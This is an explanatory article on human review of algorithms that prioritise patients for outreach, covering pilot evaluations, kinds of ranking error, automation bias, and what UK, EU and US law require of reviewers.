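# Human oversight of algorithms that prioritise patients for outreach and other non-clinical tasks

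## How patient prioritisation tools work and how they go wrong

Health services usually have more patients who might benefit from a phone call, an invitation or an offer of help than their staff can contact. Many now use a prioritisation tool, which is software that scores or ranks patients to decide who is first to get a non-clinical action, such as a reminder call. The patients who rank high enough for staff to contact them make up the outreach list, and the cut-off is the score or rank above which a patient enters that list. The tool affects who hears from the health service, although it does not diagnose or prescribe. Human oversight centres on the reviewer, the person who checks the tool's output before staff act on it. Other people contribute to oversight by approving the tool, auditing it and answering complaints about it.

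### From patient record to phone call

In 2024 a large hospital trust in Manchester piloted a tool meant to cut missed outpatient appointments. Laverty, McCawley and colleagues (2025) watched staff use it and counted the calls, and reported their findings in *Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance*.

The tool used patient records, including details of each appointment and the patient's earlier ones. An American supplier had built it on American data, and its weights were then tuned on about 18 months of the trust's own data. The supplier had removed sex, ethnicity and other protected characteristics after concerns in the United States about bias.

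Every such model needs a prediction target, the outcome its developers train it to predict. In Manchester the target was failure to attend without notice. The trust wanted to know which patients a call would help, which is a slightly different question. A reminder is enough for someone who has forgotten the date, but a patient with no way of getting to the hospital will miss the appointment even after several calls.

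The model was a random forest, a method that pools the results of many decision trees. It turned the records into a score between 0 and 1, and the trust sorted the scores into low, medium and high bands. The trust wanted the high band to hold a suitable number of people, so it set the boundaries after looking at early results and the share of patients in each band, and they don't mark any change in a patient's health.

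Clerical staff were meant to run a report that listed upcoming appointments with their bands, then phone patients, high-risk ones first, to confirm attendance and offer transport or an interpreter. In the first phase, the nine services called between 3% and 39% of the patients they could have called. Most staff did not use the script, and some calls lasted 20 seconds. In one service, staff phoned 53% of high-risk patients and 15% of low-risk ones. In practice, the clerks' available time set a second cut-off that nobody had chosen. Carter, in *How are Shelford trusts working to reduce missed appointments*, gives later figures for the whole trust: staff called 5% of high-risk patients in 2024 and 14% in 2025.

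Who contacts the patients varies between hospitals. South Warwickshire University NHS Foundation Trust's *NHS volunteers are being supercharged* describes volunteers who ring patients at high risk of missing appointments and can offer transport, a new date or someone to meet them at the hospital.

### Care coordination and preventive care

Programmes that offer much more than a reminder follow the same steps. One example is care coordination, in which a team arranges services for people with several needs at once. NHS England's *AI to help South West NHS spot people at risk* (2023) describes Brave AI, which looks for patterns in general practice records and estimates each patient's risk of an unplanned hospital admission in the next year. Teams of nurses, pharmacists, social prescribers and doctors then contact those in need. In ITV News' *How AI is being used to spot early warning signs*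 (2023), Matthew Dolman, a clinical lead at NHS Somerset, explained that the tool appeals because there is "a finite number of people to do the work", and a team that can see five patients in a day cannot use a list of hundreds.

Some developers build the staffing limit into the labels. The software company Oracle's tool marks the top 10% of patients as High, the bottom 10% as Low and everyone else as Medium, according to its documentation, *AI Patient Prioritization*. The labels therefore show how patients rank against each other rather than their absolute risk, and the High group makes up the same share of a healthy population as of a sick one.

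California's Department of Health Care Services (DHCS) ranks members of Medi-Cal, the state's public insurance programme for people on low incomes, every month. Its *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2026) explains that the department limited the high-risk tier to about 10% of members because that was roughly what health plans could manage. When the DHCS team applied the original thresholds to newer data, 12.1% of adults fell into the high-risk tier. The team reset the thresholds to bring the share back to about 10%, so on balance about 2% of adults dropped out of the tier with no change in their health or their records. DHCS's *About RSST* states that plans must use the tiers to prioritise outreach from 1 January 2027.

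A third use is inviting patients to preventive care. *Improving cardiovascular population risk in primary care* (Bongaerts, Vos and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of PROSPERA, a Dutch trial in 22 general practices. The trial sorts patients into normal, high and extra-high panels based on whether they already have cardiovascular disease and whether they have met treatment goals for measures such as blood pressure and cholesterol. It uses fixed rules to sort them, whereas the Manchester and California tools use trained predictions. The research team updates the panels every three months, and a doctor or practice nurse reviews the list and decides whom to invite. Results are due in 2028, so PROSPERA is evidence of how such a list can work, but not yet of whether it helps.

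Bongaerts and colleagues report that Dutch practices now invite people by surname, date of birth or date of last visit. PROSPERA would replace this arbitrary ranking, which nobody reviews for error.

### Why "non-clinical", and why the label is disputed

The label "non-clinical" comes partly from American device law. FDA's *Step 2*, a page in the US Food and Drug Administration's guide for software makers, quotes a statute under which software for the "administrative support of a health care facility" is not a medical device. The statute's examples include appointment schedules, population health management and "analysis of historical claims data to predict future utilization", which is close to what the tools above do. The label also reflects the fact that a ranking doesn't recommend a drug, test or operation. Bongaerts and colleagues write that their own panels do "not constitute a treatment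 algorithm".

Similar tools can be classified differently. NHS Somerset's *What is Brave AI and how will it help patients in Somerset* calls Brave AI "a medical device", although its job closely resembles that of the Californian ranking. British and American law define devices separately, so this is not a contradiction, but a tool's job alone evidently does not determine its classification. The classification can also change with the tool's use. Flagel (2026), in *Prediction without intervention*, argues that a missed-appointment score is likely to become part of a medical device once a health system feeds it into a clinical risk model that triggers an escalation of care.

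The more serious dispute is about consequences. Flagel gives the hypothetical example of a woman with chronic hypertension who misses a prenatal visit at 28 weeks, so nobody measures her blood pressure for another month. He also cites research in which missed primary care appointments were associated with up to three times the mortality, and more than eight times in patients with mental health conditions. These associations don't establish that missed appointments cause deaths. The research adjusted for illness, but Laverty and colleagues note that people who miss many appointments also tend to be poorer, which a phone call would not change.

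Trials give a better idea of how much a reminder call improves attendance. Flagel summarises an American trial by Shah and colleagues in which high-risk patients assigned to reminder calls missed 22.8% of visits, against 29.2% without. That is about one extra visit kept for every sixteen patients assigned to calls. *From prediction to practice*, a study of calls before MRI scans, found almost no difference (21.9% against 22.0%). Patients who answered the phone did attend more often than those whom staff failed to reach, but they might have come anyway.

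So failing to call a patient once will usually do no harm, but will occasionally do serious harm. FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024) found more benefits than risks, though it covered a very broad class of software that includes wellness apps and electronic records. In July 2026 the agency asked for new evidence on patient safety, including ways to monitor overreliance on such software, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2026). "Non-clinical" seems a fair description of what these tools recommend, but a poor guide to how much harm their mistakes can do.

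### Kinds of error

A risk score for missed appointments is a probability, so one high-risk patient turning up does not by itself show that the score was wrong. In the Manchester service with figures for each risk band, 32.4% of high-risk patients missed their appointments before the calls began, so about two-thirds attended. Identifying an error requires comparing the list with the facts about a patient or with the purpose of the programme.

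A tool can prioritise the wrong patient when her record is out of date or incorrect. For example, if a woman has bowel cancer screening at another hospital and nobody updates her record, she still appears as overdue. *Screening for Success*, a study at a health centre in Birmingham, Alabama, began with 2,061 apparently overdue patients and found 243 whose screening was up to date.

**Wrongful inclusion** means listing a patient who does not fit the programme's purpose. Stale data is one cause, but it can also happen when the score is sound. Some Manchester patients had already confirmed through an app when they received a reminder call, and found the call irritating. In *Effect of Reminding Patients to Complete Fecal Immunochemical Testing*, American outreach staff sent letters to 3,462 adults whom a record search had marked as overdue for screening. After checking returned mail and medical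 records, they removed 740, more than a fifth. They removed another 244 after posting the test kits, some of them because the patient reported earlier screening. That list came from a simple search, not a ranking, but a ranking built on the same records would have the same faults.

An **omission** occurs when a patient fits the programme's purpose but ranks below the cut-off. Suppose a man with worsening heart failure joined a practice last month and his old notes have not arrived. His record is nearly empty, so his score is low and nobody calls him. Omissions are common even in a tool that works as its designers intended. California's high-risk tier left out 77 of every 100 adults who went on to have one of the outcomes that the state's models predict. Much of this follows from the 10% limit, because well over a tenth of adults had at least one such outcome. Even a perfect ranking would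 have left many of them out.

How a tool handles missing data affects how many patients it wrongly includes and how many it wrongly leaves out. Oracle's tool labels patients without a score "No Data" and does not rank them. PROSPERA counts a measurement missing for more than two years as an unmet goal, which can raise the patient's priority, on the theory that such patients have dropped out of care. California places newborns it cannot match to a parent in the high-risk tier. The last two approaches are meant to miss fewer people, even if that means contacting some unnecessarily.

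A **systematic fault** misranks a whole group in the same direction. If a tool treats past hospital visits as a sign of need, people who struggle to get to a hospital will rank too low. The best-known case is an American care management algorithm that predicted cost instead of need. California built separate models of underused care partly to avoid this problem, but a disparity remains in its pregnancy models. Among members who later had an adverse event, the models picked out Spanish speakers about a fifth less often than the state average. DHCS's advisers thought this was consistent with the generally better health outcomes of Hispanic people. That may explain why fewer of them cross a common threshold, but it doesn't help those who had an adverse event and were not on the list.

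People can produce the same pattern even when the software works correctly. All three Manchester observers noted that some clerks appeared to skip patients on the call list, such as those whose names were not obviously British.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough, even when it is wrong. A reviewer with this bias might keep the woman with up-to-date screening on the list because the tool put her there, or never consider the man with the empty record because the tool left him off.

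### Where a person can act

The natural time to question a tool's prediction target, cut-off and treatment of whole groups is during approval, before anyone uses it. Flagel describes an American health system that piloted outreach with a supplier's missed-appointment model but refused, for equity reasons, to use the same scores to overbook clinics. Careful approval cannot correct an individual patient's out-of-date record.

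**Reviewing each case** happens after the tool produces its list and before anyone calls the patients. The Dutch practice nurses do this, and so did the staff who struck 740 names from the screening list. A reviewer's decision to add, remove or move a patient against the tool's ranking is an override. A documented review is one that leaves a record of who looked, at what, when, what they decided and why. Under UK data protection law, it also matters whether the reviewer takes an active part and can change the outcome. Case review is well suited to catching stale data and patients who were wrongly included. It is weak at catching omissions, because a reviewer who works down the list doesn't see the patients missing from it.

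**Auditing samples** means checking some cases closely to estimate how the tool does on the rest. Before launch, DHCS had health plans check 100 high-risk and 100 low-risk members against the plans' own assessments. Checking the low-risk members is more unusual and arguably more useful. A random sample of patients from below the cut-off, called a below-the-line sample, is a direct way to look for patients the tool missed.

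**Answering a patient's complaint** comes last, and it depends on the patient knowing there is something to complain about. KHS's *ECM Outreach and Engagement* (2025), the policy of a Californian health plan, provides for monthly stratification to find members eligible for intensive care management. Members the plan turns down get a written notice and a right of appeal, but those the stratification never picked out get no notice because they were never refused.

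## What UK and European law asks of the reviewer

Data protection law in the UK and the EU limits an organisation's freedom to take important decisions about people without real human involvement. It does not require a health service to have anyone check an outreach list, but the limits don't apply when a person genuinely reviews the decision rather than just approving the algorithm's output. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires organisations to train and equip the people in charge of oversight for some tools.

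### The three questions in UK law

The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) is the UK's version of the EU's main data protection law. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, on automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied in full since 5 February 2026.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the data protection regulator, explained the new articles in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. In one chapter, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO reduces them to three questions ("ADM" is automated decision-making):

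1. Is a system making a decision about a person?
2. Is the decision significant, meaning that it has a legal effect or a similarly significant effect on that person?
3. Is it solely automated, meaning that nobody has meaningful involvement in taking it?

If any answer is no, the restrictions do not apply. If all three are yes, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22B adds stricter conditions for sensitive data such as health records. Article 22D lets ministers, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that specify whether a given kind of human involvement is meaningful or a given kind of decision is significant.

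The ICO's definition of "decision" includes any conclusion that a system reaches by evaluating personal information and that may influence what an organisation does. When organisations judge whether a decision is significant, the ICO tells them to consider its effect on a person's health, including "access to or allocation of medical interventions", and on access to essential services. A decision that hardly matters to most people can still be significant for someone at risk.

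Organisations must also consider how far a decision rests on profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's health, reliability or behaviour. A score for missed appointments or hospital admissions is profiling. The ICO is concerned that reviewers often find a profile hard to explain or challenge.

A hospital cannot pass these duties to its supplier. Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) points out that the rules bind whoever uses the output to make decisions about people, regardless of who built the tool. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of global turnover, whichever is higher.

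The guidance is still a draft. The ICO closed its consultation on 29 May 2026, and on 30 September the Information Commission replaced it, with the same powers (UK government, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). The regulator's list of planned guidance, *Technology*, gives "Winter 2026" for the final version. On 13 November, in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the Information Commission still called its guidance on automated decisions "forthcoming". A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, will follow. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to write it, and Arnold & Porter do not expect it to take effect before 2027.

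### What counts as meaningful involvement

The Act does not define "meaningful", so the ICO's draft is the best guide for now. In the ICO's view, the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
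- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

A clerk who phones down a list without any power to change it lacks authority. A doctor who has the authority but sees only the label "high risk" cannot weigh the data behind it. The training has to cover the particular system, so a general course on data protection would not be enough. (Whether training makes reviewers better at finding errors is a separate question.)

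The ICO expects the reviewer to meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The review must also come before the organisation applies the decision, while someone can still change it. Typing in the data does not count as human involvement, and neither does designing the system, which happens long before it ranks any particular patient.

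The ICO says organisations "should keep a record of how the human was involved in the decision". It uses "should" here but "must" when it discusses timing, so a missing record may not by itself turn a reviewed decision into an automated one. But a hospital without records would find it hard to prove that the review took place, and calling the tool "decision support" will not help prove it. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO found many employers described their recruitment tools this way, though the tools often ran with no meaningful human involvement.

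The ICO's example of adequate review is difficult to apply to outreach lists. In the example, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The manager therefore reviews the case of the person who could be harmed. With an outreach list, the patients who stand to lose are those the tool does not flag, so a nurse may give every patient on the list a meaningful review without ever opening the record of anyone below the cut-off.

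A low rank probably counts as a decision about a patient under the ICO's broad definition, because the system has evaluated her data and nobody phones her as a result. Reviewing a sample of the patients ranked below the cutoff would not solve the legal problem, even if the sample is carefully planned, because the patients outside it still go unreviewed.

### Why health data matter

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* relaxed the rules on automated decisions for most personal data. The ICO, as quoted by Inside Privacy, describes the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". According to the Act's explanatory notes, the old conditions still apply to "special category" data, which include data about health and ethnic origin.

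Almost every prioritisation tool falls under the stricter rules. Article 22B covers significant decisions based "entirely or partly" on special category data, and in *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026) the ICO applies it even to small amounts. The ICO also includes inferred data, so if a tool is designed to infer something about a patient's health, the result is health data, however uncertain the inference. A model that predicts hospital admissions is clearly covered, and one that predicts missed appointments probably is too if it uses the fact that the appointment is at a cancer clinic.

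An organisation that takes a significant decision on such data without meaningful human involvement needs explicit consent, a contract or legal authority.

Consent is poorly suited to outreach. A service that relies on it can base the decision only on data that the patient has explicitly agreed to let it use. Because a ranking compares a whole population, the service would also need agreement from the patients it never calls. The ICO also advises public authorities to avoid relying on consent, since people may feel they cannot refuse (*How do we carry out ADM lawfully?*, 2026).

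Contracts are little more help to the NHS, because patients do not usually have one with their hospital. They are more useful to a private company that sells remote consultations. The ICO gives the example of a provider whose automated triage is necessary for its contract with the patient. Even then, the provider must show a substantial public interest.

That leaves decisions "required or authorised by law", which also need a substantial public interest. The ICO reads "authorised" broadly, so no statute has to mention automation, and a general statutory or common law power may be enough if automation is the most reasonable and proportionate way to achieve the purpose. The organisation should document why it is.

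A hospital that wants to use this route still faces two obstacles. First, health services usually process patient data under Article 9(2)(h) of the UK GDPR, which covers the provision and management of care, but Article 22B requires them to rely on Article 9(2)(g), which covers substantial public interest. The hospital's purpose must also meet one of 23 conditions in the Data Protection Act 2018. Second, the processing must be necessary, and the ICO does not regard speed or consistency as enough to show this. If a nurse could reasonably review the list, the hospital will struggle to explain why it needed to leave out that review. Many services will find it easier to organise a real review than to meet these requirements.

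### A rule that a person sets

Suppose a practice manager decides that staff will call every patient over 75 who has no review booked, and a computer prints the names. The ICO's closest example is a business that decides which payment cards to accept and uses a system to reject the others. The business has made the decision and the system only applies it. By the same reasoning, the manager, not the computer, has decided whom to call, so nobody has to review the names, even though they come from health records.

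This depends on the rule being simple. The ICO also states, in *What is ADM?* (2026), that automated decision-making need not involve complex algorithms, and it does not count a system's designer as a human participant in its decisions. Setting a rule becomes designing a system somewhere between "over 75" and a formula that adds up points for twenty items in the record. The ICO contrasts the card business with a lettings platform whose software rates would-be tenants as higher or lower risk. A points formula that labels patients "high need" seems closer to the lettings platform, even if a person chose every weight.

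Out-of-date records can still put the wrong patients on the manager's list. The UK GDPR's general duty to keep personal data accurate applies however the practice draws up the list.

### Ranking patients for reminder calls

A model that predicts missed appointments evaluates people's behaviour, so its ranking is a decision under the ICO's definition. If clerks simply call patients in the order listed, the decision is also solely automated. It is less clear whether the decision is significant.

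One can argue that a low rank has very little effect on a patient. She keeps her appointment and misses only a phone call, and in the trials described earlier, calls made a modest difference to attendance or almost none. Missing a call is closer to the ICO's example of a video service recommending what to watch, which the ICO considers unlikely to have a significant effect, than to a refusal of benefits.

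Some patients, though, are offered transport or an interpreter during the call, and may miss the appointment without that help. The ICO accepts that similar decisions can be significant for some people and trivial for others. It advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can confidently tell the two groups apart. Applying the safeguards is not enough for a tool that uses health data, because its significant automated decisions must also meet one of the conditions in Article 22B.

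A ranking for reminder calls is probably not a significant decision, as long as patients can arrange transport or an interpreter in some other way. It could become one if the hospital used the same scores to overbook clinics or to discharge people who often miss appointments.

### Ranking patients for care coordination

More is at stake when a ranking decides who gets one of a few care coordination places. The ICO's list of relevant effects includes the allocation of medical interventions and access to essential public services. Its guidance also gives the fairly close example of a hospital algorithm that sorts incoming patients into urgency categories and triages them accordingly. The ICO treats this as automated decision-making if no human is meaningfully involved. A ranking for care coordination likewise uses predicted risk to decide who gets help first, and patients further down the list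 get none once the places run out.

Some differences count against the comparison. People arriving at a hospital are asking for care and may need it within minutes, whereas a patient on a general practice register may never have heard of care coordination. She is not entitled to a place, and she keeps her ordinary care whether or not she gets one. Arranging services for someone is also not obviously a "medical intervention".

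Whether the decision is significant depends largely on whether patients can enter the programme another way. If the ranking is the only way in, the service has in effect turned away the patients below the cut-off without looking at them, and it would be prudent to treat the decision as significant. A low rank affects patients much less if doctors can refer them, they can refer themselves, and a person considers each request.

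Teams using Brave AI could meaningfully review each patient the tool flags, but they could hardly do so for everyone else on the register. A service in this position can open other routes into the programme, or try to show that it has legal authority for the automated part and provide the safeguards in Article 22C. Under the explanatory notes, organisations can inform people through general notices if these are clear and easy to find. A practice could therefore use a notice to tell all its patients that it ranks them and how to ask for a person to reconsider.

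### The EU's Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The EU still has the kind of rule that the UK replaced. Article 22 of its GDPR gives people the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that lays down safeguards, or based on explicit consent. For health data, an organisation needs suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a substantial public interest recognised in law. Fieldfisher's *Automated individual decision making, including profiling* reproduces the former UK article, which was nearly identical.

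For tools that use health records, UK and EU law remain fairly similar. The main difference is that the EU's legal exception requires a law that itself protects the people affected, while the ICO would accept a general power. Fines under the EU rule can be large. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, connects Article 22 with an €825 million fine for Uber.

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had worked out the score, but the agency described its method only in outline and argued that the bank had taken the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score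 led to refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned that treating only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would have no duty to.

A health insurer or regional authority that scores patients to help clinics decide whom to contact is in a similar position to SCHUFA. If the clinics almost always follow the score, and the consequences for patients are significant, Article 22 can apply to the body that produced the score, even if someone at the clinic looks at it briefly first.

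The judgment does not set how often a reviewer must depart from the score. Few overrides may mean that the reviewer is not paying attention, or that the list is good. A count of overrides cannot distinguish these explanations, so it helps to record the reasons for each decision. UK courts may take the judgment into account but do not have to follow it, because it came after the UK left the EU.

In a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court confirmed that people are entitled to a genuine explanation of an automated decision's logic and result, as Chambers notes. A clinic will need its supplier's help to provide one.

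### When the AI Act applies

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 concern "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed by use in Annex III. Point 5(a) of the annex covers systems that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance and services, "including healthcare services", or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. Point 5(d) covers emergency calls and the triage of emergency patients, which are not outreach.

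The manager's rule about patients over 75 falls outside the Act, because software that only carries out rules written by people is not an AI system under the Act's definition. A ranking for reminder calls is probably not high-risk, because the patient already has an appointment and nobody is evaluating whether she is eligible for it.

Care coordination is again the difficult case. A public body that uses a ranking to choose who gets a place is arguably granting a service. But everyone in the ranking may already be eligible, in which case the tool only determines the order of the offers. That second argument gets weaker as places get scarcer, because eligibility doesn't help a patient who is never offered a place. Point 5(a) does not cover a private clinic acting on its own account.

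Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the list if they pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a human assessment. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and predicting a patient's admission or need is profiling. A predictive ranking that falls within point 5(a) is therefore high-risk even if a nurse makes the outreach decision and the supplier describes the ranking as preparation for it.

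Three articles of the Act concern the people who oversee the tool. Article 14 requires the developer to build the system so that those people can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor how the system works, and to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The system generates these logs automatically, so they need not show what a reviewer thought or why. Article 4, which also applies to AI that is not high-risk, requires organisations to take measures to give staff who work with AI a sufficient understanding of it.

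None of these articles requires a person to look at every case. A hospital could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act by having a trained member of staff monitor the ranking and step in when something looks wrong. If the ranking also produced significant decisions, that would not be enough to satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies to each decision. If a nurse carefully reviews every patient, the decisions may fall outside Article 22, but the hospital still has its duties under the AI Act.

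The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties on Annex III systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. In March 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each backed a fixed date of 2 December 2027 in their negotiating positions. A service should confirm the date in the final text, published in the EU's Official Journal, before planning around the delay. Article 4 has applied since February 2025, although the Commission proposed replacing it with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage training.

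### Where medical device law begins

In both the UK and the EU, whether software is a medical device depends mainly on the purpose its manufacturer intends. Software for booking appointments, billing or managing staff is not a device merely because a hospital uses it. Software that processes a patient's data for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing or monitoring disease, is generally a device. The EU's Medical Device Regulation also lists the "prediction" and "prognosis" of disease, which the older definition in the UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 does not include.

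A tool that predicts missed appointments so that clerks can phone people is therefore likely to count as administrative in both the UK and the EU. One that predicts a patient's decline so that a clinical team can prevent it is much closer to being a medical device, which may be why NHS Somerset calls Brave AI one. In the EU, this classification also affects oversight, because AI that is a medical device and needs an outside body's assessment before sale is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, whether or not its use appears in Annex III.

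## What United States rules ask of the reviewer

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR. A hospital that ranks patients for outreach has to consider separate rules on discrimination and medical devices, and a federal hospital also has to consider rules on the government's use of AI. These rules are much less detailed than the ICO's guidance about what a reviewer should do with each patient.

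### The civil rights rule on decision support tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the Office for Civil Rights (OCR) at the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". OCR's preamble (Federal Register, 2024) defines such a tool as "any automated or non-automated tool, mechanism, method, technology, or combination thereof" that an organisation uses "to support clinical decision-making" in its health programmes. Both paper flowcharts and trained models can therefore qualify.

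Paragraph (a) of the rule, *45 CFR 92.210* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), prohibits discrimination through the use of these tools. Paragraph (b) requires an organisation to make "reasonable efforts" to identify the tools it uses whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Paragraph (c) requires it to make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

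The two duties depend on a tool's inputs, not on how it ranks people. OCR does not require organisations to identify every tool that measures a protected characteristic indirectly, although discrimination by proxy is still unlawful. The care management algorithm that predicted cost instead of need did not use race as an input, yet it ranked Black patients too low. A hospital that looked only for tools with race as an input would have missed it.

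Most models of health risk use age and so fall under paragraph (b), which may close some of this gap. The text of paragraph (c) then requires organisations to mitigate "the risk of discrimination" without limiting this to age. However, OCR expects less effort where age is the input, and may accept evidence that its use is clinically justified. An organisation that has reason to suspect a tool could discriminate should also consult public sources or ask the developer.

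### Whether an outreach ranking counts

The definition requires a link to clinical decision-making, and the preamble contains support for both a broad and a narrow reading of that link.

On the broad reading, the tools OCR covers include "screening, risk assessment, and eligibility tools" and tools for administrative decisions about groups of patients. They also include "predictive decision support interventions", a category from a separate HHS rule for software developers. According to a footnote, such an intervention can be a patient list or a reminder message. Commenters' examples of harmful tools included algorithms that use past spending to predict need, and OCR did not suggest that these were out of scope.

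The narrow reading relies on a list of exclusions that includes patient scheduling, billing and staffing. OCR excludes these only "when such activities are unrelated to clinical decision-making affecting patient care", so calling a product a scheduling tool does not by itself exclude it. But OCR also asked for comments on whether to extend the rule to tools that do not directly affect patient care, such as those for patient scheduling and some kinds of resource allocation. This suggests that the rule does not already cover all of them. The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* likewise concludes that many tools used in health care fall outside the definition.

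Section 92.210 therefore probably does not cover a ranking that clerks use only to decide whom to remind about an existing appointment. It probably does cover a ranking that nurses use to decide who gets care coordination, because the nurses are deciding what care a patient receives. Invitations to preventive care seem closer to care coordination, particularly when a clinician chooses whom to invite.

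The practice manager's rule about calling everyone over 75 is treated differently in the United States than under the EU's AI Act, because the American definition includes non-automated tools. Age is the rule's only input, so if the call leads to a clinical review, an American practice would need to be able to justify the threshold.

Section 1557's general ban on discrimination still applies to a health programme that uses a tool outside 92.210. A clinic therefore could not use a scheduling score to discriminate by race, but it has no specific duty to check the score's inputs.

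### Policies, training and human review

Several commenters asked OCR to make organisations adopt written policies, train their staff and report every year on how they use algorithms. OCR refused to require any specific measure, but it encouraged written policies, monitoring, a complaints process and training in the proper use of the tools.

The HHS Office for Civil Rights gives the fullest account of human review in *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter to health organisations. Its suggestions include "human in the loop" review by a qualified professional, having staff override and report potentially discriminatory decisions, training staff to interpret a tool's decisions, and auditing how the tool performs in real use. The letter does not specify how many cases a person should review or what the record should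 contain.

OCR decides case by case whether an organisation's efforts were reasonable. It expects more of a large hospital with an IT department than of a small practice, and it may consider whether the organisation customised the tool or has a process for evaluating the tools it adopts. A hospital that tunes a supplier's model on its own patients, as the Manchester trust did, could therefore face closer scrutiny than one that uses the model as sold.

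The preamble also warns against using a tool as a substitute for a provider's clinical judgement. OCR said it would consider whether an organisation had given professionals incentives to follow an algorithm against their own judgement. That could matter for a service that formally allows a nurse to override a ranking but marks her down whenever she does.

Patients can do little to check whether organisations follow these rules. OCR decided not to require organisations to tell patients which tools they use, although it called disclosure good practice. If staff record a tool's use in a patient's medical record, the patient can obtain that information through the ordinary right of access, but a patient whom the tool ranked too low to get a call may have no such entry.

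OCR expected hospitals to learn about a tool's inputs partly from disclosures that another HHS office, ONC, requires of developers of certified health software. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that ONC cut 14 certification criteria and revised seven in October 2026. A hospital that relies on these disclosures should check that its supplier still has to make them, or write the same requirement into the supplier's contract.

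### Whether the civil rights rule still stands

The rule is still in force, but its future is uncertain. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulation that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. Section 92.210 is not among the affected provisions listed in HHS's notice of the judgment (Federal Register, 2026), which confirms that the other provisions "remain in force".

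A change to how Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies may matter more. Title VI covers race, colour and national origin. On 23 July 2026 HHS announced that it was ending Title VI liability for disparate impact, which is when a practice puts one group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. OCR will still treat statistical disparities as possible evidence of intentional discrimination.

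LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the change is limited to Title VI. But section 1557 borrows its prohibited grounds from Title VI and other older statutes, so HHS could come to read paragraph (a) of 92.210 just as narrowly for race. That would weaken the rule considerably for outreach rankings, because a health service rarely intends its ranking to disadvantage anyone. The duties in paragraphs (b) and (c) would be less affected, because neither depends on proof of intent.

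For example, a complaint about the disparity for Spanish speakers in California's pregnancy models would now be hard to bring under Title VI without evidence of intent. Its prospects under section 1557 are unclear.

HHS also plans to propose a new section 1557 rule. The Center for Reproductive Rights expects it to concern sex discrimination, but HHS had not published the text when the centre wrote *Trump Administration Releases the Long Overdue 2026 Unified Agenda*. OCR's letter on AI is easier to withdraw than a rule, because an agency can withdraw guidance without a formal rulemaking. OCR withdrew several older guidance documents in January 2026, but PolicyRisk's *HHS Ditches Outdated Civil Rights Docs for Simpler Rules* (2026) does not list the AI letter among them.

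Complying with the rule can be difficult even while it stands. *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination* (La Cava, 2025) uses a simulation to illustrate the problems of interpreting the rule for tools that stratify patients by risk, and proposes a standard implementation guide.

### Where device law draws the line

American device law excludes two kinds of software that are relevant here, and only one of the exclusions mentions human review.

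Congress did not make human review a condition of the exclusion for administrative software. A missed-appointment score used only to choose which patients clerks phone can qualify even if nobody checks it.

The other exclusion covers clinical decision support software, which gives health professionals recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. To qualify, the software must work from medical information about the patient or from general medical knowledge, and must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on the software.

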